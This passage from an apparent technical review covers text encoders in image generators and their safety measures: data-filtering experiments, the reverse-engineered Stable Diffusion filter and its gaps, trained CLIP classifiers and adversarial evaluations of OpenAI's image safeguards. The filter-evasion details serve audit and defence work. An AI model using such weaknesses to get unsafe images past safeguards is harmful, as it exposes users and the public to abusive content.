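| Mistral-7B | last | 0.675 | 0.556 | 0.524 |
| Mistral-7B | layer 15 of 33 | 0.725 | 0.651 | 0.585 |
| Mistral-7B | normalised average of all | 0.769 | 0.716 | 0.630 |
| bge-Gemma2 | last | 0.737 | 0.654 | 0.623 |
| bge-Gemma2 | normalised average of all | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.712 |

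Using only their last layer, all four ordinary language models scored between 0.675 and 0.710, below T5-XXL, although each had more parameters. The gap was largest on prompts that compare things, such as one asking for only the largest tomato to be red. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training task, because the last layers of a decoder-only model specialise in predicting the next word piece, which requires different information from describing the scene so far.

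Using every layer solved most of this problem. If h₁ to h_N are the states of one word piece at successive layers, the generator receives

c = (1/N) Σᵢ LayerNorm(hᵢ)

LayerNorm puts the layers on the same scale before averaging. Otherwise, a layer whose numbers were 100 times larger than the others' would dominate the average. Without LayerNorm, the average for Mistral-7B scored lower, at 0.731. *GRAN-TED* (2025) cites later studies that also found the normalised average better than any single layer. For T5-XXL, the change made almost no difference (0.747 against 0.741), probably because its last layers do not have to predict the next word.

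Size does not explain all the differences. The encoder gte-Qwen2 has 7 billion parameters but scored 0.482, well below CLIP, which has 354 million. Like bge-Gemma2, it is a language model fine-tuned to summarise a text in a single vector. Wang and colleagues suspect that such training can make the separate token states less useful. CLIP's training also concentrates on one vector, so its token states may have the same weakness. The weakness is not inevitable, though, because bge-Gemma2 had the best score of all.

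### A result in CLIP's favour

Chen, Qian and colleagues at Apple (2025) got nearly the opposite ranking in *DiT-Air*. They trained a generator with 321 million parameters on 1.5 billion pictures, using a captioning model to write nine-tenths of the captions. They compared T5-XXL with two of Apple's own encoders, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters and a CLIP text encoder with 335 million. Apple's CLIP encoder processes each word piece using the whole prompt, while OpenAI's uses only earlier word pieces.

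In the table below, higher scores are better for every metric except FID, where lower is better. PickScore and the aesthetics score estimate what people would prefer. GenEval and T2I-CompBench test whether the picture contains the right objects with the right properties and relations.

| Measure | CLIP | Language model, last layer | Language model, layers 28 and 42 of 56 | T5-XXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
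| FID | 16.0 | 16.0 | 15.9 | 17.5 |
| CLIP score | 32.8 | 32.0 | 32.3 | 31.8 |
| PickScore | 20.3 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GenEval | 70.4 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 65.3 |
| Aesthetics | 5.58 | 5.57 | 5.60 | 5.46 |
| T2I-CompBench | 51.4 | 48.6 | 50.7 | 48.0 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from the last-layer comparison that CLIP leads on most measures, but their layer experiment weakens that conclusion. With two intermediate layers, the language model clearly beats CLIP on GenEval, comes close to it on T2I-CompBench, and is about level on FID and aesthetics. CLIP's other leads are on the CLIP score and PickScore, which are both computed with CLIP models and may favour pictures steered by a similar encoder. T5-XXL trails on every measure in the table, even though the generator trained with it had the lowest validation loss, meaning that it predicted its training target best on held-out pictures.

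The same study compared a text-only language model with a multimodal one. The text-only model scored higher on GenEval (72.6 against 70.0) and slightly lower on T2I-CompBench (48.6 against 49.2). This gives little support to the argument that an encoder must already align language with vision, at least when the input is only text.

### Why the rankings differ

T5-XXL outperformed CLIP by 0.119 in one study and did worse than CLIP in the other. Each team changed only the encoder within its own study, but almost everything else differed between the two studies.

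Prompt length probably explains part of the difference. Wang and colleagues trained on detailed captions, so they used a language model to expand the benchmark's prompts into detailed descriptions. CLIP's 77-token limit would cut off the end of a long description. The researchers name this limit, along with CLIP's smaller size and weaker language understanding, as a likely cause of its low score. GenEval's prompts are short phrases, such as a request for two objects of different colours, and fit easily within the limit.

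The two CLIP encoders were also different models. Apple trained its own, and its GenEval score rose from 68.3 to 70.4 when each word piece could use the whole prompt instead of only the text before it. But even the one-directional version scored higher than T5-XXL, at 65.3, so access to the whole prompt does not explain the reversal.

The generators also received the text in different ways. Wang and colleagues used cross-attention, while Apple's generator updates the token states together with the picture, as FLUX does. Apple's generator also receives a pooled embedding. This could have favoured CLIP, because contrastive training makes CLIP's pooled embedding a good summary of the prompt, and T5 has no comparable vector. However, Wang and colleagues found little benefit when they added pooled embeddings from two language models, and LongCat-Image's developers found little benefit from theirs.

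Finally, Apple's generator was less than half the size of the other one. A small network may have trouble converting T5's purely linguistic states into visual information, which CLIP's states already contain to some extent. No experiment has tested this directly. *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), a survey of the field, recommends judging the encoder, the layers that adapt its output and the generator separately. It cites studies in which much smaller encoders lost little quality after suitable training, and others in which generators failed to use information that the text embeddings contained.

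A more recent comparison, in *i1* (2026), again favours the T5 design. The encoders from T5Gemma, Google's newer family of models with a separate encoder, outperformed both representative decoder-only models and CLIP-style encoders. Adding a second or third encoder improved results further, and the best combination included a CLIP-style model, FG-CLIP 2. But much of that gain may have come from the adapter layers added with each encoder, so the popularity of mixed encoders is weak evidence that CLIP supplies something language models lack.

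The experiments show that a text-to-image model doesn't need a contrastively trained text encoder, but not which kind of encoder works better. A fair test of contrastive training would compare encoders of the same size, trained on the same text, with and without the task of matching images to captions. None of these studies did that.

### Training the same generator on more and less unsafe data

Newer open generators produce more unsafe pictures than older ones. *No Safe Dose* reports that, across 17 models released between October 2022 and early 2026, the share of outputs that a safety classifier flagged rose by about 6 percentage points a year on one set of mostly adversarial prompts. Over the same years, developers replaced CLIP with language models, but they also changed the training data, enlarged the generators and made the pictures more realistic. The trend alone does not show which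 change caused the increase.

Felix Friedrich's team, which ran this survey, therefore trained its own models with the PRX architecture, a transformer of 1.2 billion parameters. The standard text encoder was a frozen T5-Gemma. The 7.94 million training pictures came from the generators FLUX and Midjourney. LlavaGuard, a vision-language model that applies a written safety policy, flagged 96,000 of them, or 1.2%. The team made one collection without the flagged pictures, and added copies of them to make two others in which their share was 5% and 9.6%. Two smaller collections kept the original share of 1.2%, and another had all 96,000 flagged pictures among only a million.

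Each trained model produced 10,000 pictures, from 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 adversarial ones. The adversarial prompts covered nine categories equally, including hate, violence, nudity, weapons and self-harm. Many prompts came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts. They are closer to real requests for unsafe pictures than to prompts that an attacker has optimised against a particular safeguard.

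These are the percentages that LlavaGuard judged unsafe for the four large collections:

| Unsafe training images | Safe prompts | Adversarial prompts | All prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.2 | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| 1.2% | 0.9 | 22.8 | 20.6 |
| 5% | 1.0 | 28.2 | 25.5 |
| 9.6% | 0.5 | 29.2 | 26.4 |

Safe prompts gave about 1% whatever the collection. Under adversarial prompts, the first few per cent of unsafe training data did most of the damage. The researchers summarised all seven collections with a saturating curve,

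q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

where p is the percentage of unsafe training images and q the percentage of unsafe outputs. At p = 5 the fraction is about 0.84, which gives 25.5%. However large p becomes, the curve stays below 27.2%. Four fitted numbers for seven collections make this a convenient description rather than a law.

The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The same 96,000 pictures led to 20.6% unsafe outputs when mixed into the full collection and 26.2% when mixed into a million images. Doubling the number of training steps for a model trained on 0.6% unsafe images raised the rate only from 18.4% to 18.8%. A developer with a much larger collection therefore can't assume that a small percentage of unsafe images will become harmless, or that their large absolute number will raise the rate of unsafe outputs.

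Outputs with nudity and sexual content rose closely with the share of unsafe training images, while hate and self-harm showed no consistent relation to it. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the flagged training images, yet raising the unsafe share from zero to 9.6% added only 0.8 points to unsafe outputs in that category. This may be because a model can already learn what objects such as knives look like from ordinary pictures.

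### The effect of the encoder

To measure the encoder's contribution, the researchers retrained the generator with OpenAI's CLIP and with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned to weaken its representation of unsafe concepts. They trained with each encoder on the original collection and on the one without flagged images. The figures show the percentage of all 10,000 outputs that each classifier judged unsafe. The last classifier, Stable Diffusion's own filter, is built on CLIP.

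| Text encoder | LlavaGuard, 1.2% unsafe data | LlavaGuard, 0% | LlamaGuard 3, 0% | ShieldGemma 2, 0% | Stable Diffusion filter, 0% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T5-Gemma | 20.6 | 16.6 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 9.2 |
| CLIP | 18.5 | 14.7 | 7.7 | 17.2 | 9.2 |
| SafeCLIP | 13.0 | 9.6 | 3.9 | 11.1 | 5.9 |

Cleaning the data lowered LlavaGuard's rate by 3.4 to 4.1 points with every encoder. Switching from CLIP to SafeCLIP lowered it by about 5 points on either collection, and the rate fell with all four classifiers. Combining clean data with SafeCLIP gave a rate of 9.6%, less than half the 20.6% for the standard encoder on the original data.

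The safety training barely affected image quality on ordinary captions. CLIP and SafeCLIP had nearly equal FIDs (29.2 and 29.0) and nearly equal scores on ImageReward, a model of human preferences (−1.49 and −1.48). T5-Gemma had a better ImageReward score, −1.23, which adds a little to the evidence against choosing CLIP for image quality.

### How much of the remaining risk comes from the encoder

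The first version of *No Safe Dose*, from May 2026, attributed the 16.6% that remained after cleaning to the text encoder, calling it an "irreducible floor rooted in the text encoder's own pretraining". The researchers argued that because T5-Gemma was trained on web text, its output links words to unsafe meanings even if the generator never sees an unsafe picture. They withdrew most of this claim after further experiments. In the revised version, they conclude that the encoder influences the floor but does not explain it, and that the main cause is in the generator.

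The evidence supports the revision. T5-Gemma was not trained contrastively, yet its floor was close to CLIP's. The 1.9-point gap between them is too small to rank the two, because five models trained on the clean collection from different random starts had averages from 14.5% to 19.3%. The true variation may be smaller, since the published table of those runs repeats its first row as its first column, which looks like an error, and two later runs agreed to within 0.4 points. Either way, these results give no reason to think that contrastive pretraining makes a generator especially unsafe.

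The first version also noted that a generator three times as large had nearly the same floor, 16.3%, and used the same encoder. But the two generators also shared training data, so either the encoder or the data could explain the similar floors.

A more direct test tried to delete unsafe meaning from the encoder's output. The researchers averaged the embeddings of 400 unsafe prompts and 400 safe ones, and took the difference as an "unsafe direction". With u as that direction scaled to length 1, they removed it from the encoder's output c at generation time:

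c′ = c − (c · u) u

Over 256 prompts with 16 pictures each, the unsafe rate was 15.6% before removing the average direction and 16.8% after. Removing a random direction instead gave 15.4%. Each figure has a margin of error of about 1.1 points, so removing the average direction had no detectable benefit. This rules out the risk depending on that one direction, at least in T5-Gemma. The encoder could still pass on the same meaning through many directions, or through different ones for violence and nudity.

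SafeCLIP's advantage over CLIP is the best evidence that the encoder matters, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the original one. SafeCLIP may reduce unsafe pictures because it no longer clearly conveys what an unsafe prompt requests. A generator that never receives the request for a wound will seldom draw one, even if it can. If so, the ordinary CLIP encoder adds no danger beyond conveying the prompt accurately. The ordinary-caption scores show that SafeCLIP still handles prompts in general, but the experiment did not measure how well it preserves the harmless parts of an unsafe prompt. Whatever the mechanism, about two-thirds of CLIP's 14.7% rate of unsafe pictures remained with SafeCLIP.

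#### Classifier error

False alarms probably account for some of the floor. The four classifiers gave rates from 9.2% to 19.3% on the same pictures from the T5-Gemma model, so the size of the floor depends heavily on the classifier. The 1% rate on safe prompts shows that false alarms are rare on ordinary pictures, but adversarial prompts produce many more borderline pictures.

Malformed pictures may also inflate the measured unsafe rates. The model trained on clean data had an unsafe rate of 33.5% a quarter of the way through training and 15.6% at the end. It seems unlikely that the model was twice as capable of drawing unsafe scenes at the earlier point. A classifier could mistake distorted bodies for injuries, and the researchers saw LlavaGuard flag damaged pictures after one fine-tuning run went too far. Human ratings of a sample would show how many of the flagged pictures are really unsafe,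 but all the published rates come from classifiers.

LlavaGuard's opposite error, missing unsafe training pictures, explains less. At least two of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the supposedly clean collection. When the researchers kept only pictures that all four classifiers passed, the floor fell to 13.6%. Some of that fall might have come from having fewer pictures, so they also compared two collections of 769,000 pictures each. The floor was only 1.5 points lower with the stricter collection (13.8%) than with the other (15.3%).

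#### Harmless parts in new combinations

A generator that has learned bodies, skin, knives and red liquid from harmless pictures can combine them when a prompt asks for it. The revised paper regards this as the likeliest source of the floor. It would explain why clean photographs from the web gave a higher floor, 23.1%, than clean pictures from other generators, if photographs teach more realistic components. (The photographs also differed in their captions and came in a smaller collection, 1.5 million, so this comparison is not decisive.)

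Results from repeated generation fit the same explanation. When the researchers generated 16 pictures for each of 256 prompts, 57% of the prompts never gave an unsafe picture, 2% always did, and about 40% sometimes did. For these 40%, whether the parts combine into something unsafe depends on the random noise at the start. A test with one picture per prompt therefore understates how many prompts can produce an unsafe picture, and a user who gets a safe one can try again.

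The experiment does not directly trace any unsafe output to its harmless parts. One could do this by removing a component, such as all knives, from the clean collection and checking whether the corresponding unsafe scenes disappear. For now, recombination is the best-supported explanation, mainly because the alternatives explain too little.

### Fine-tuning on safe pictures

Developers usually follow the main training with a short round of fine-tuning on attractive pictures. The researchers did this with Alchemist, a set of about 3,000 pictures chosen for their quality. None of the four classifiers flagged any of these pictures, yet the unsafe rate rose for the models trained on all seven collections. For the model trained on the clean collection, it rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, nearly the rate for the model trained on 5% unsafe data before fine-tuning.

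The text encoder was frozen throughout, so the change took place in the generator. The fine-tuning pictures contained nothing unsafe, but they may have made the model better at drawing whatever a prompt describes. More realistic pictures of the same scenes could also be easier for a classifier to recognise as unsafe. Both explanations are consistent with the rise across successive public models.

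Clean data still helped after fine-tuning, but less than before. The model trained on 9.6% unsafe images reached 32.2%, so the gap between the two extremes narrowed from 9.8 points to 6.9.

SafeCLIP did not prevent the rise. The researchers also fine-tuned two of the clean models more briefly on the Alchemist pictures and scored them on 4,000 of the test prompts. The model with SafeCLIP went from 9.2% to 18.6%, and the one with T5-Gemma went from 15.8% to 24.5%. Both rose by about 9 points, so the SafeCLIP model remained about 6 points lower. A safer encoder can keep its benefit through later training, but a developer has to choose it early because the generator learns throughout its training to use one particular encoder's output.

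## Filters that compare images with concept vectors

A developer can add a check on finished pictures even long after training the generator. Such a check uses only the picture, so it works with any generator. Stable Diffusion's 2022 release included one that relies entirely on CLIP's embeddings. The code for this check is public, so outsiders could find out what it blocks and why.

### The Stable Diffusion filter, step by step

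Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, reconstructed from the code how the filter in version 1.4 works:

1. CLIP's image encoder turns the finished picture into an embedding of 768 numbers.
2. The filter compares this embedding with three "special care" concepts. If the cosine similarity with any of them exceeds that concept's threshold, the filter lowers all the thresholds in the next step by 0.01.
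3. The filter compares the same embedding with 17 other concept vectors, each with its own threshold.
4. If even one of the 17 cosines exceeds its threshold, the user gets a black picture.

The developers made all 20 concept vectors in advance by running short phrases through CLIP's text encoder. The user's prompt plays no part. If v is the picture's embedding, and cᵢ and tᵢ are the vector and threshold for concept i, the filter blocks the picture when, for at least one i,

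cos(v, cᵢ) > tᵢ − a

Here a is 0.01 if a special care concept is near and 0 otherwise.

The 17 thresholds run from 0.18 to 0.22, which is low for a match, as expected from the modality gap. Small differences also matter a lot, because CLIP multiplies similarity scores by 100 before converting them to probabilities. A lead of 0.01 therefore makes one caption 2.7 times as probable as another.

As an example, take a picture of adults at a swimming pool. The thresholds below are real and the cosines are invented.

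| Concept | Picture's cosine | Normal threshold | Lowered threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "sexual" | 0.165 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| "nude" | 0.184 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| "porn" | 0.150 | 0.19 | 0.18 |

No cosine exceeds its normal threshold, so the user sees the picture. Suppose the scene also includes a child, and the three cosines stay the same, but the picture has a cosine of 0.23 with the special care concept "young child", whose threshold is 0.22. The filter then lowers the thresholds by 0.01, so the cosine of 0.184 with "nude" is now too high, and the filter blocks a harmless family picture. The developers may well have accepted such errors, since missing a sexual picture of a child is far worse than blocking a harmless one.

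### What the audit found

The developers published the 20 vectors but not the phrases behind them. To recover the phrases, Rando and colleagues ran long lists of words through the same text encoder and looked for embeddings that had a cosine similarity of 1 with a stored vector. This took about a minute on a graphics card rentable for less than a dollar. They identified 15 of the 17 main concepts exactly and found close matches for the other two. They later learned that the full list was already public in the repository for a CLIP-based detector of explicit images from LAION, the organisation behind LAION-2B.

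One close match was "naked person", with a cosine of 0.93, but according to LAION's list the actual phrase was "naked child". Content policies treat these two phrases very differently, even though their embeddings point in nearly the same direction.

All 17 concepts are sexual, such as "nude", "porn" and "explicit content". The three special care concepts describe children, but they only make the filter stricter about sexual content. The filter therefore let through every violent picture that Rando and colleagues generated, including those of children, and it did not restrict realistic pictures of public figures. Even sexual content covered by its list could get past it fairly easily.

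The filter also blocked harmless pictures. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump in a swimsuit, jumping into a pool. The filter blocked 8 of the 15 results, none of them explicit. When they replaced Trump's name with "Joe Biden", "Penelope Cruz", "a man" or "a woman", it blocked none. All the blocked examples they published exceeded the threshold for "nsfw" ("not safe for work"), and some also exceeded those for "uncensored" and "18+". Certain abstract images that showed no people also triggered the filter.

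With only fifteen pictures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 79%. The audit also did not measure how often the filter errs on ordinary pictures. But the contrast between the names is hard to explain by chance, and the missing concepts are plainly absent from the list.

Rando and colleagues told the developers about these problems, and the developers acknowledged that the filter was far from perfect and explained that they had hidden the phrases to spare users from explicit words. Rando and colleagues argue that hiding the phrases did more harm than good, because a company building on Stable Diffusion could not tell that it needed a separate filter for violence. CompVis' *Model Card for stable-diffusion-safety-checker* lists CLIP as the parent model but has "More information needed" in many other fields.

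The gap in coverage still matters for research. *No Safe Dose* uses the filter as one of its four classifiers, but only two of the paper's nine categories of adversarial prompts, sexual content and nudity, match what the filter covers. Its agreement with the other three classifiers is therefore weak evidence about violence or hate.

### Three causes of failure

This kind of filter can fail because its concept list is incomplete, a threshold is too high or too low, or the embedding places a harmless picture close to a forbidden concept, and each problem needs a different fix.

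Adjusting the threshold for "nude" will not make the filter catch a picture of a stabbing, so the developers would have to add concepts for violence. This takes little work, since each new vector requires only a phrase and one run of the text encoder. But one match is enough to block a picture, so every added concept brings more false alarms. If each of the 17 concepts wrongly flagged a different 0.5% of harmless pictures, the filter would wrongly block 8.5% of them, and another 17 concepts with the same error rate could double that. Some concepts, such as "hateful", may not give a usable vector.

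Misplaced thresholds are easier to correct. Suppose two unsafe pictures have cosines of 0.22 and 0.24 with a concept vector, and two harmless ones have 0.17 and 0.20. A threshold of 0.19 blocks both unsafe pictures and one harmless one, while a threshold of 0.21 blocks only the unsafe ones. Finding the better threshold requires labelled pictures. Some services let customers choose their own. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a model that accepts text and images and returns a score and a yes-or-no flag for each category, so a customer can set a stricter or looser threshold than the flag's.

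Suppose that one harmless portrait has a cosine of 0.23. Any threshold that lets it through also lets through the unsafe picture at 0.22. The pictures of Trump seem to have had this problem, because Rando and colleagues found that CLIP places them close to "nsfw". A higher threshold for "nsfw" would have let them through, but would probably also have missed some explicit pictures. Nobody has traced where the association comes from. People attach "nsfw" to many kinds of posts as a warning, not as a description of something visible, so its vector may reflect what the word appears alongside online.

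Testing a filter on labelled pictures can show which of the last two problems it has. If the AUC (here, how reliably unsafe pictures score higher than harmless ones) is high but the filter makes many errors, the threshold is probably wrong. If the AUC is low, no threshold will work well, and the filter needs different vectors.

### Training a classifier on CLIP's features

One alternative keeps CLIP's image encoder but learns from labelled pictures which directions matter. When the picture's embedding v and the concept vector c both have length 1, the filter's test for a single concept is

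v · c − t > 0

This is already a linear classifier, although its weights c come from a phrase and nobody has fitted them to any pictures. A trained classifier uses

v · w + b > 0

where training chooses the weights w and the constant b to separate safe pictures from unsafe ones. The encoder itself stays frozen, so training is cheap.

An invented example shows how trained weights can work better than a word's embedding. Suppose the first entry of an embedding measures nudity, the second measures resemblance to internet jokes, and the third covers everything else. A nude photograph has the embedding (0.25, 0, 0.97), a harmless picture of a politician has (0, 0.35, 0.94), and the word "nsfw" has (0.8, 0.6, 0). The word's dot product is 0.20 with the nude photograph and 0.21 with the politician, so no threshold can block only the nude photograph. Replacing the word's embedding with the weights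 (1, 0, 0) gives scores of 0.25 and 0, and a threshold between them blocks only the nude photograph. Training can find such weights if the examples include harmless pictures of politicians.

OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) confirms that the company built a filter this way, using a frozen CLIP image encoder and a small additional model that predicts a safety score. The filter checked every finished picture for "racy" content, OpenAI's term for nudity and sexual material.

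The main difficulty was labelling the pictures. OpenAI's staff first ran each prompt through a text moderation tool and gave the resulting picture the same label as the prompt. But an unsafe prompt can produce a safe picture, so many labels were wrong. They then scored the pictures with an image moderation service from Microsoft. Its yes-or-no decision was unreliable for their purposes, so they ranked the pictures by its confidence score and checked 1,024 of them by hand to find a better threshold for relabelling.

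Pictures with only a small offensive area were also hard to detect, because such an area may barely change the picture's embedding. To train the classifier on these cases, the team pasted a racy image over a fifth of the area of each of 100,000 harmless pictures. They also made copies with a harmless image pasted in the same place, so that the classifier wouldn't simply learn to look for a pasted rectangle. For finished pictures that were not square, they scored three overlapping crops and kept the highest score.

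The table shows the effect of these changes on three internal test sets, in per cent. Each row includes the changes from the rows above it. The hard64 set contains 64 racy pictures, many with only a small offensive area.

| Version of the classifier | eval1: racy pictures caught | eval1: false alarms | alpha: racy pictures caught | hard64: racy pictures caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels mostly from prompts | 88.9 | 22.3 | 73.5 | 1.6 |
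| Better training settings | 87.6 | 16.9 | 83.0 | 10.9 |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 87.4 | 9.6 | 89.8 | 37.5 |
| More cleaned data | 88.2 | 10.6 | 92.5 | 48.4 |
| Pasted images | 88.1 | 10.4 | 92.5 | 64.1 |
| Three crops | 88.1 | 10.4 | 93.9 | 78.1 |

On hard64, the number of pictures the classifier caught rose from 1 of 64 to 50. The encoder never changed, so the improvement came from better labels, better examples and the crops. Adding the crops alone to the original classifier raised the count only from 1 to 2. The frozen embeddings contained much more information than the first classifier used, just as CLIP's embeddings had contained colour information that linear probes could recover. The table does not compare a trained classifier with concept vectors, since the classifier in the first row was also trained.

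A false alarm rate of 10.4% would be high for everyday use. If 100 of 10,000 pictures are racy, a classifier with the rates in the last row for eval1 would block 88 of them, along with about 1,030 harmless pictures. The false alarm rate in everyday use may be much lower if eval1 contains unusually many borderline cases, but the system card does not describe its contents.

OpenAI also used the classifier to change pictures. If it flagged one, the system ran the prompt again and steered the denoising away from whatever raised the racy score. This resembles CLIP guidance with the sign reversed. On prompts that looked innocent but tended to produce suggestive pictures, the share of suggestive results fell to 0.7% in OpenAI's released version. But OpenAI's evaluations relied on output classifiers, and steering a generator with a classifier may do nothing except improve its score on that classifier.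 Nichol and colleagues had suspected a similar problem with CLIP guidance.

### Training-data filters and unequal errors

Developers can run the same kind of classifier over a training set before the generator learns from it. For DALL-E 2, OpenAI trained its own classifiers for graphic violence and sexual content. Staff wrote a specification for each category and collected a few hundred positive and negative examples. They then used active learning, in which the unfinished classifier helps choose the next pictures to label. They ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset with a conservative threshold, accepting the loss of some harmless images in order to miss fewer violent or sexual ones.

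When a training-data filter wrongly removes a harmless picture, no user notices, but many such errors change what the generator learns. OpenAI reports in the DALL·E 3 system card that its sexual-content filters removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women, which biased the model against generating women. It says this may have happened because public image collections contain more sexualised pictures of women, or because the classifier learned to treat women as a sign of sexual content.

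A filter for explicit images can reduce women's share of the training data by wrongly removing more harmless pictures of women than of men. If it removes 15% of 1,000 harmless pictures of women and 5% of 1,000 harmless pictures of men, 850 and 950 remain, and women's share falls from 50% to 47%. A more accurate classifier would prevent this loss, but not the imbalance that arises when more of the truly explicit pictures show women, because the filter is meant to remove those. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. This kept more training data and reduced the bias, but it meant that the filters on finished pictures had to catch more.

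Rando and colleagues expected that carefully selecting training data would prevent unsafe uses much better than any output filter. Later experiments in *No Safe Dose* give that view only limited support, because many outputs were still unsafe after the data was cleaned.

Classifiers can also miss some groups more often than others. In November 2026, OpenAI published a model card for a classifier that looks for previously unknown images of child sexual abuse (OpenAI, 2026). It complements hash matching, which compares a picture's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety and Transparency*, point out that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the card. It therefore missed about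 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups.

The cause cannot be identified from a detection rate at one threshold. The classifier may rank these images well but give them lower scores. A lower threshold would then find more of them but also raise more false alarms. Or the classifier may have been trained on too few similar images and need better training data. Rodriguez and colleagues also caution that US racial categories do not measure physical appearance, and that the result matters in practice only if the test set resembles real cases. They still praise OpenAI for publishing the numbers. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether theirs do better.

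### Safeguards in OpenAI's current image services

OpenAI's newer image services use language models that can reason about a written policy. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes two layers of checks. Text classifiers check the request before generation starts. A multimodal "safety reasoning model" then checks the generator's text and image inputs and the finished picture.

OpenAI tested these layers with prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures. A separate grading model judged each picture ten times, and the consensus was used to decide whether it violated the policy. The service has an instant mode and a thinking mode, which reasons and can use tools before it generates a picture.

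| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that violated the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of violations that the image check caught | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share that the prompt check caught | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share that at least one check caught | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Violations that both checks missed | 27 | 58 |
| Share of all pictures that were safe or blocked | 99.1% | 99.2% |

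The two modes are equally safe by the last measure, even though the safeguards miss a much larger share of the bad pictures in thinking mode. In that mode the model turns many harmful requests into harmless pictures, so there are fewer bad ones to catch. An overall safety figure is therefore a poor measure of how good the filter is.

The two checks complement each other well. In instant mode, 27 violations got past both, and in thinking mode 58 did. If the checks' misses were unrelated, those numbers would be about 20 and 56. A picture that gets past the prompt check is thus only slightly more likely than others to get past the image check, at least on this fixed set of prompts. All these results depend on the grader. If it misses the same violations as the safety model, the table counts those pictures as safe.

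OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* breaks the outcomes down by category. These are the percentages for one of its two models, GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst:

| Category of prompt | Safe picture | Blocked | Unsafe picture shown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Hate | 87.7 | 11.9 | 0.36 |
| Violence and gore | 83.1 | 16.3 | 0.64 |
| Self-harm | 76.6 | 22.3 | 1.13 |
| Wrongdoing | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
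| All categories | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |

The safeguards stopped 99.4% of the sexual prompts that did not lead to a safe picture, compared with 78% of such prompts about wrongdoing. This fits the idea that nudity is easier to detect because it has a recognisable look, while whether a picture helps someone commit a crime depends on facts and context. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ in difficulty and some categories are small. Progress between versions is also uncertain. Images 2.0 showed an unsafe picture for 1.64% of the same prompts, but the difference from 1.09% is not statistically significant.

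A concept vector could not enforce some of the current rules. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures, such as infographics, that Images 2.0 had made in response to requests about dangerous substances. The expert found a few accurate enough that they might help a novice. A correct diagram and a useless one can look almost the same, so a filter has to read the text and judge its content. Image editing can also combine a harmless photograph and a harmless-sounding instruction into an abusive picture, so OpenAI added a check to Images 2.5 that examines the two together.

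Neither card gives a rate of false alarms on ordinary requests, the kind of error that the audit of Stable Diffusion's filter exposed with a single name. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with its services, so wrongly blocking one request in a thousand would affect about 4 million a week.

The cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 also do not identify the safety reasoning model's image encoder, so outsiders cannot tell whether contrastive training was used to build it. Such models often do involve contrastive training. The image encoder of Qwen2.5-VL, for example, began with CLIP-style training, which a safety classifier built on that model would inherit. Developers of smaller classifiers still openly use contrastive encoders. *MCCU-ViT*, which checks generated images for unsafe combinations of concepts, adds three small classifiers to the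 image encoder of an OpenCLIP model. Two identify the concepts in the combination, and the third identifies the type of harm.

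## Whether unsafe content forms one region of the text space

A safeguard can check or change the prompt's embedding before the model generates a picture, but this requires identifying which part of the embedding is unsafe. Several widely used methods do this with a fixed list of words. They assume that all kinds of unsafe prompts share one direction, or one small subspace (all the points reachable by combining a few directions). If so, a developer could compute that direction or subspace once and apply it to every prompt.

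Measurements published in 2026 only partly support the assumption that unsafe content forms one region of the text space. A flat boundary separates most unsafe terms from most harmless ones. But a small subspace misses much of what makes the terms unsafe, and a large one also affects harmless subjects such as surgery and boxing.

### Steering away from one list of words

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, put 20 terms into a single safety text, from "hate" and "violence" to "nudity", "drug use" and "theft". At each denoising step the network predicts the noise three times: without a prompt, with the user's prompt, and with the safety text. The method then adds a term to the usual guidance formula:

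guided prediction = unprompted + s × (prompted − unprompted − γ)

γ = μ × (safety − unprompted)

The weight μ differs from entry to entry. It is 0 where the prompted prediction exceeds the safety prediction by a small threshold or more. Elsewhere it is the absolute difference between the two, multiplied by a large constant and capped at 1. (The published formula has a maximum where the accompanying text describes a cap.)

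In the earlier example, ordinary guidance raises an entry to 2.45 (0.2 without the prompt, 0.5 with it, and a scale of 7.5). If the safety text gives 0.6, the prompted prediction is below it, so μ reaches its cap and γ is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. The result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55, so guidance now lowers the entry instead of raising it. If the safety text gave 0.3, μ would be 0 and the result would stay at 2.45.

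To test the method, Schramowski and colleagues collected I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that people had written for Stable Diffusion. Only 1.5% of the prompts counted as toxic by their wording, yet classifiers judged 39% of the resulting pictures inappropriate. Safe Latent Diffusion lowered that share to 19% at its medium setting and 9% at its strongest. The classifiers' false alarm rate is roughly 9%, so many of the remaining pictures may be harmless. FID (lower is better) on ordinary captions rose from 14.4 to 18.8, although people rated the pictures at least as good as the originals about 63% of the time.

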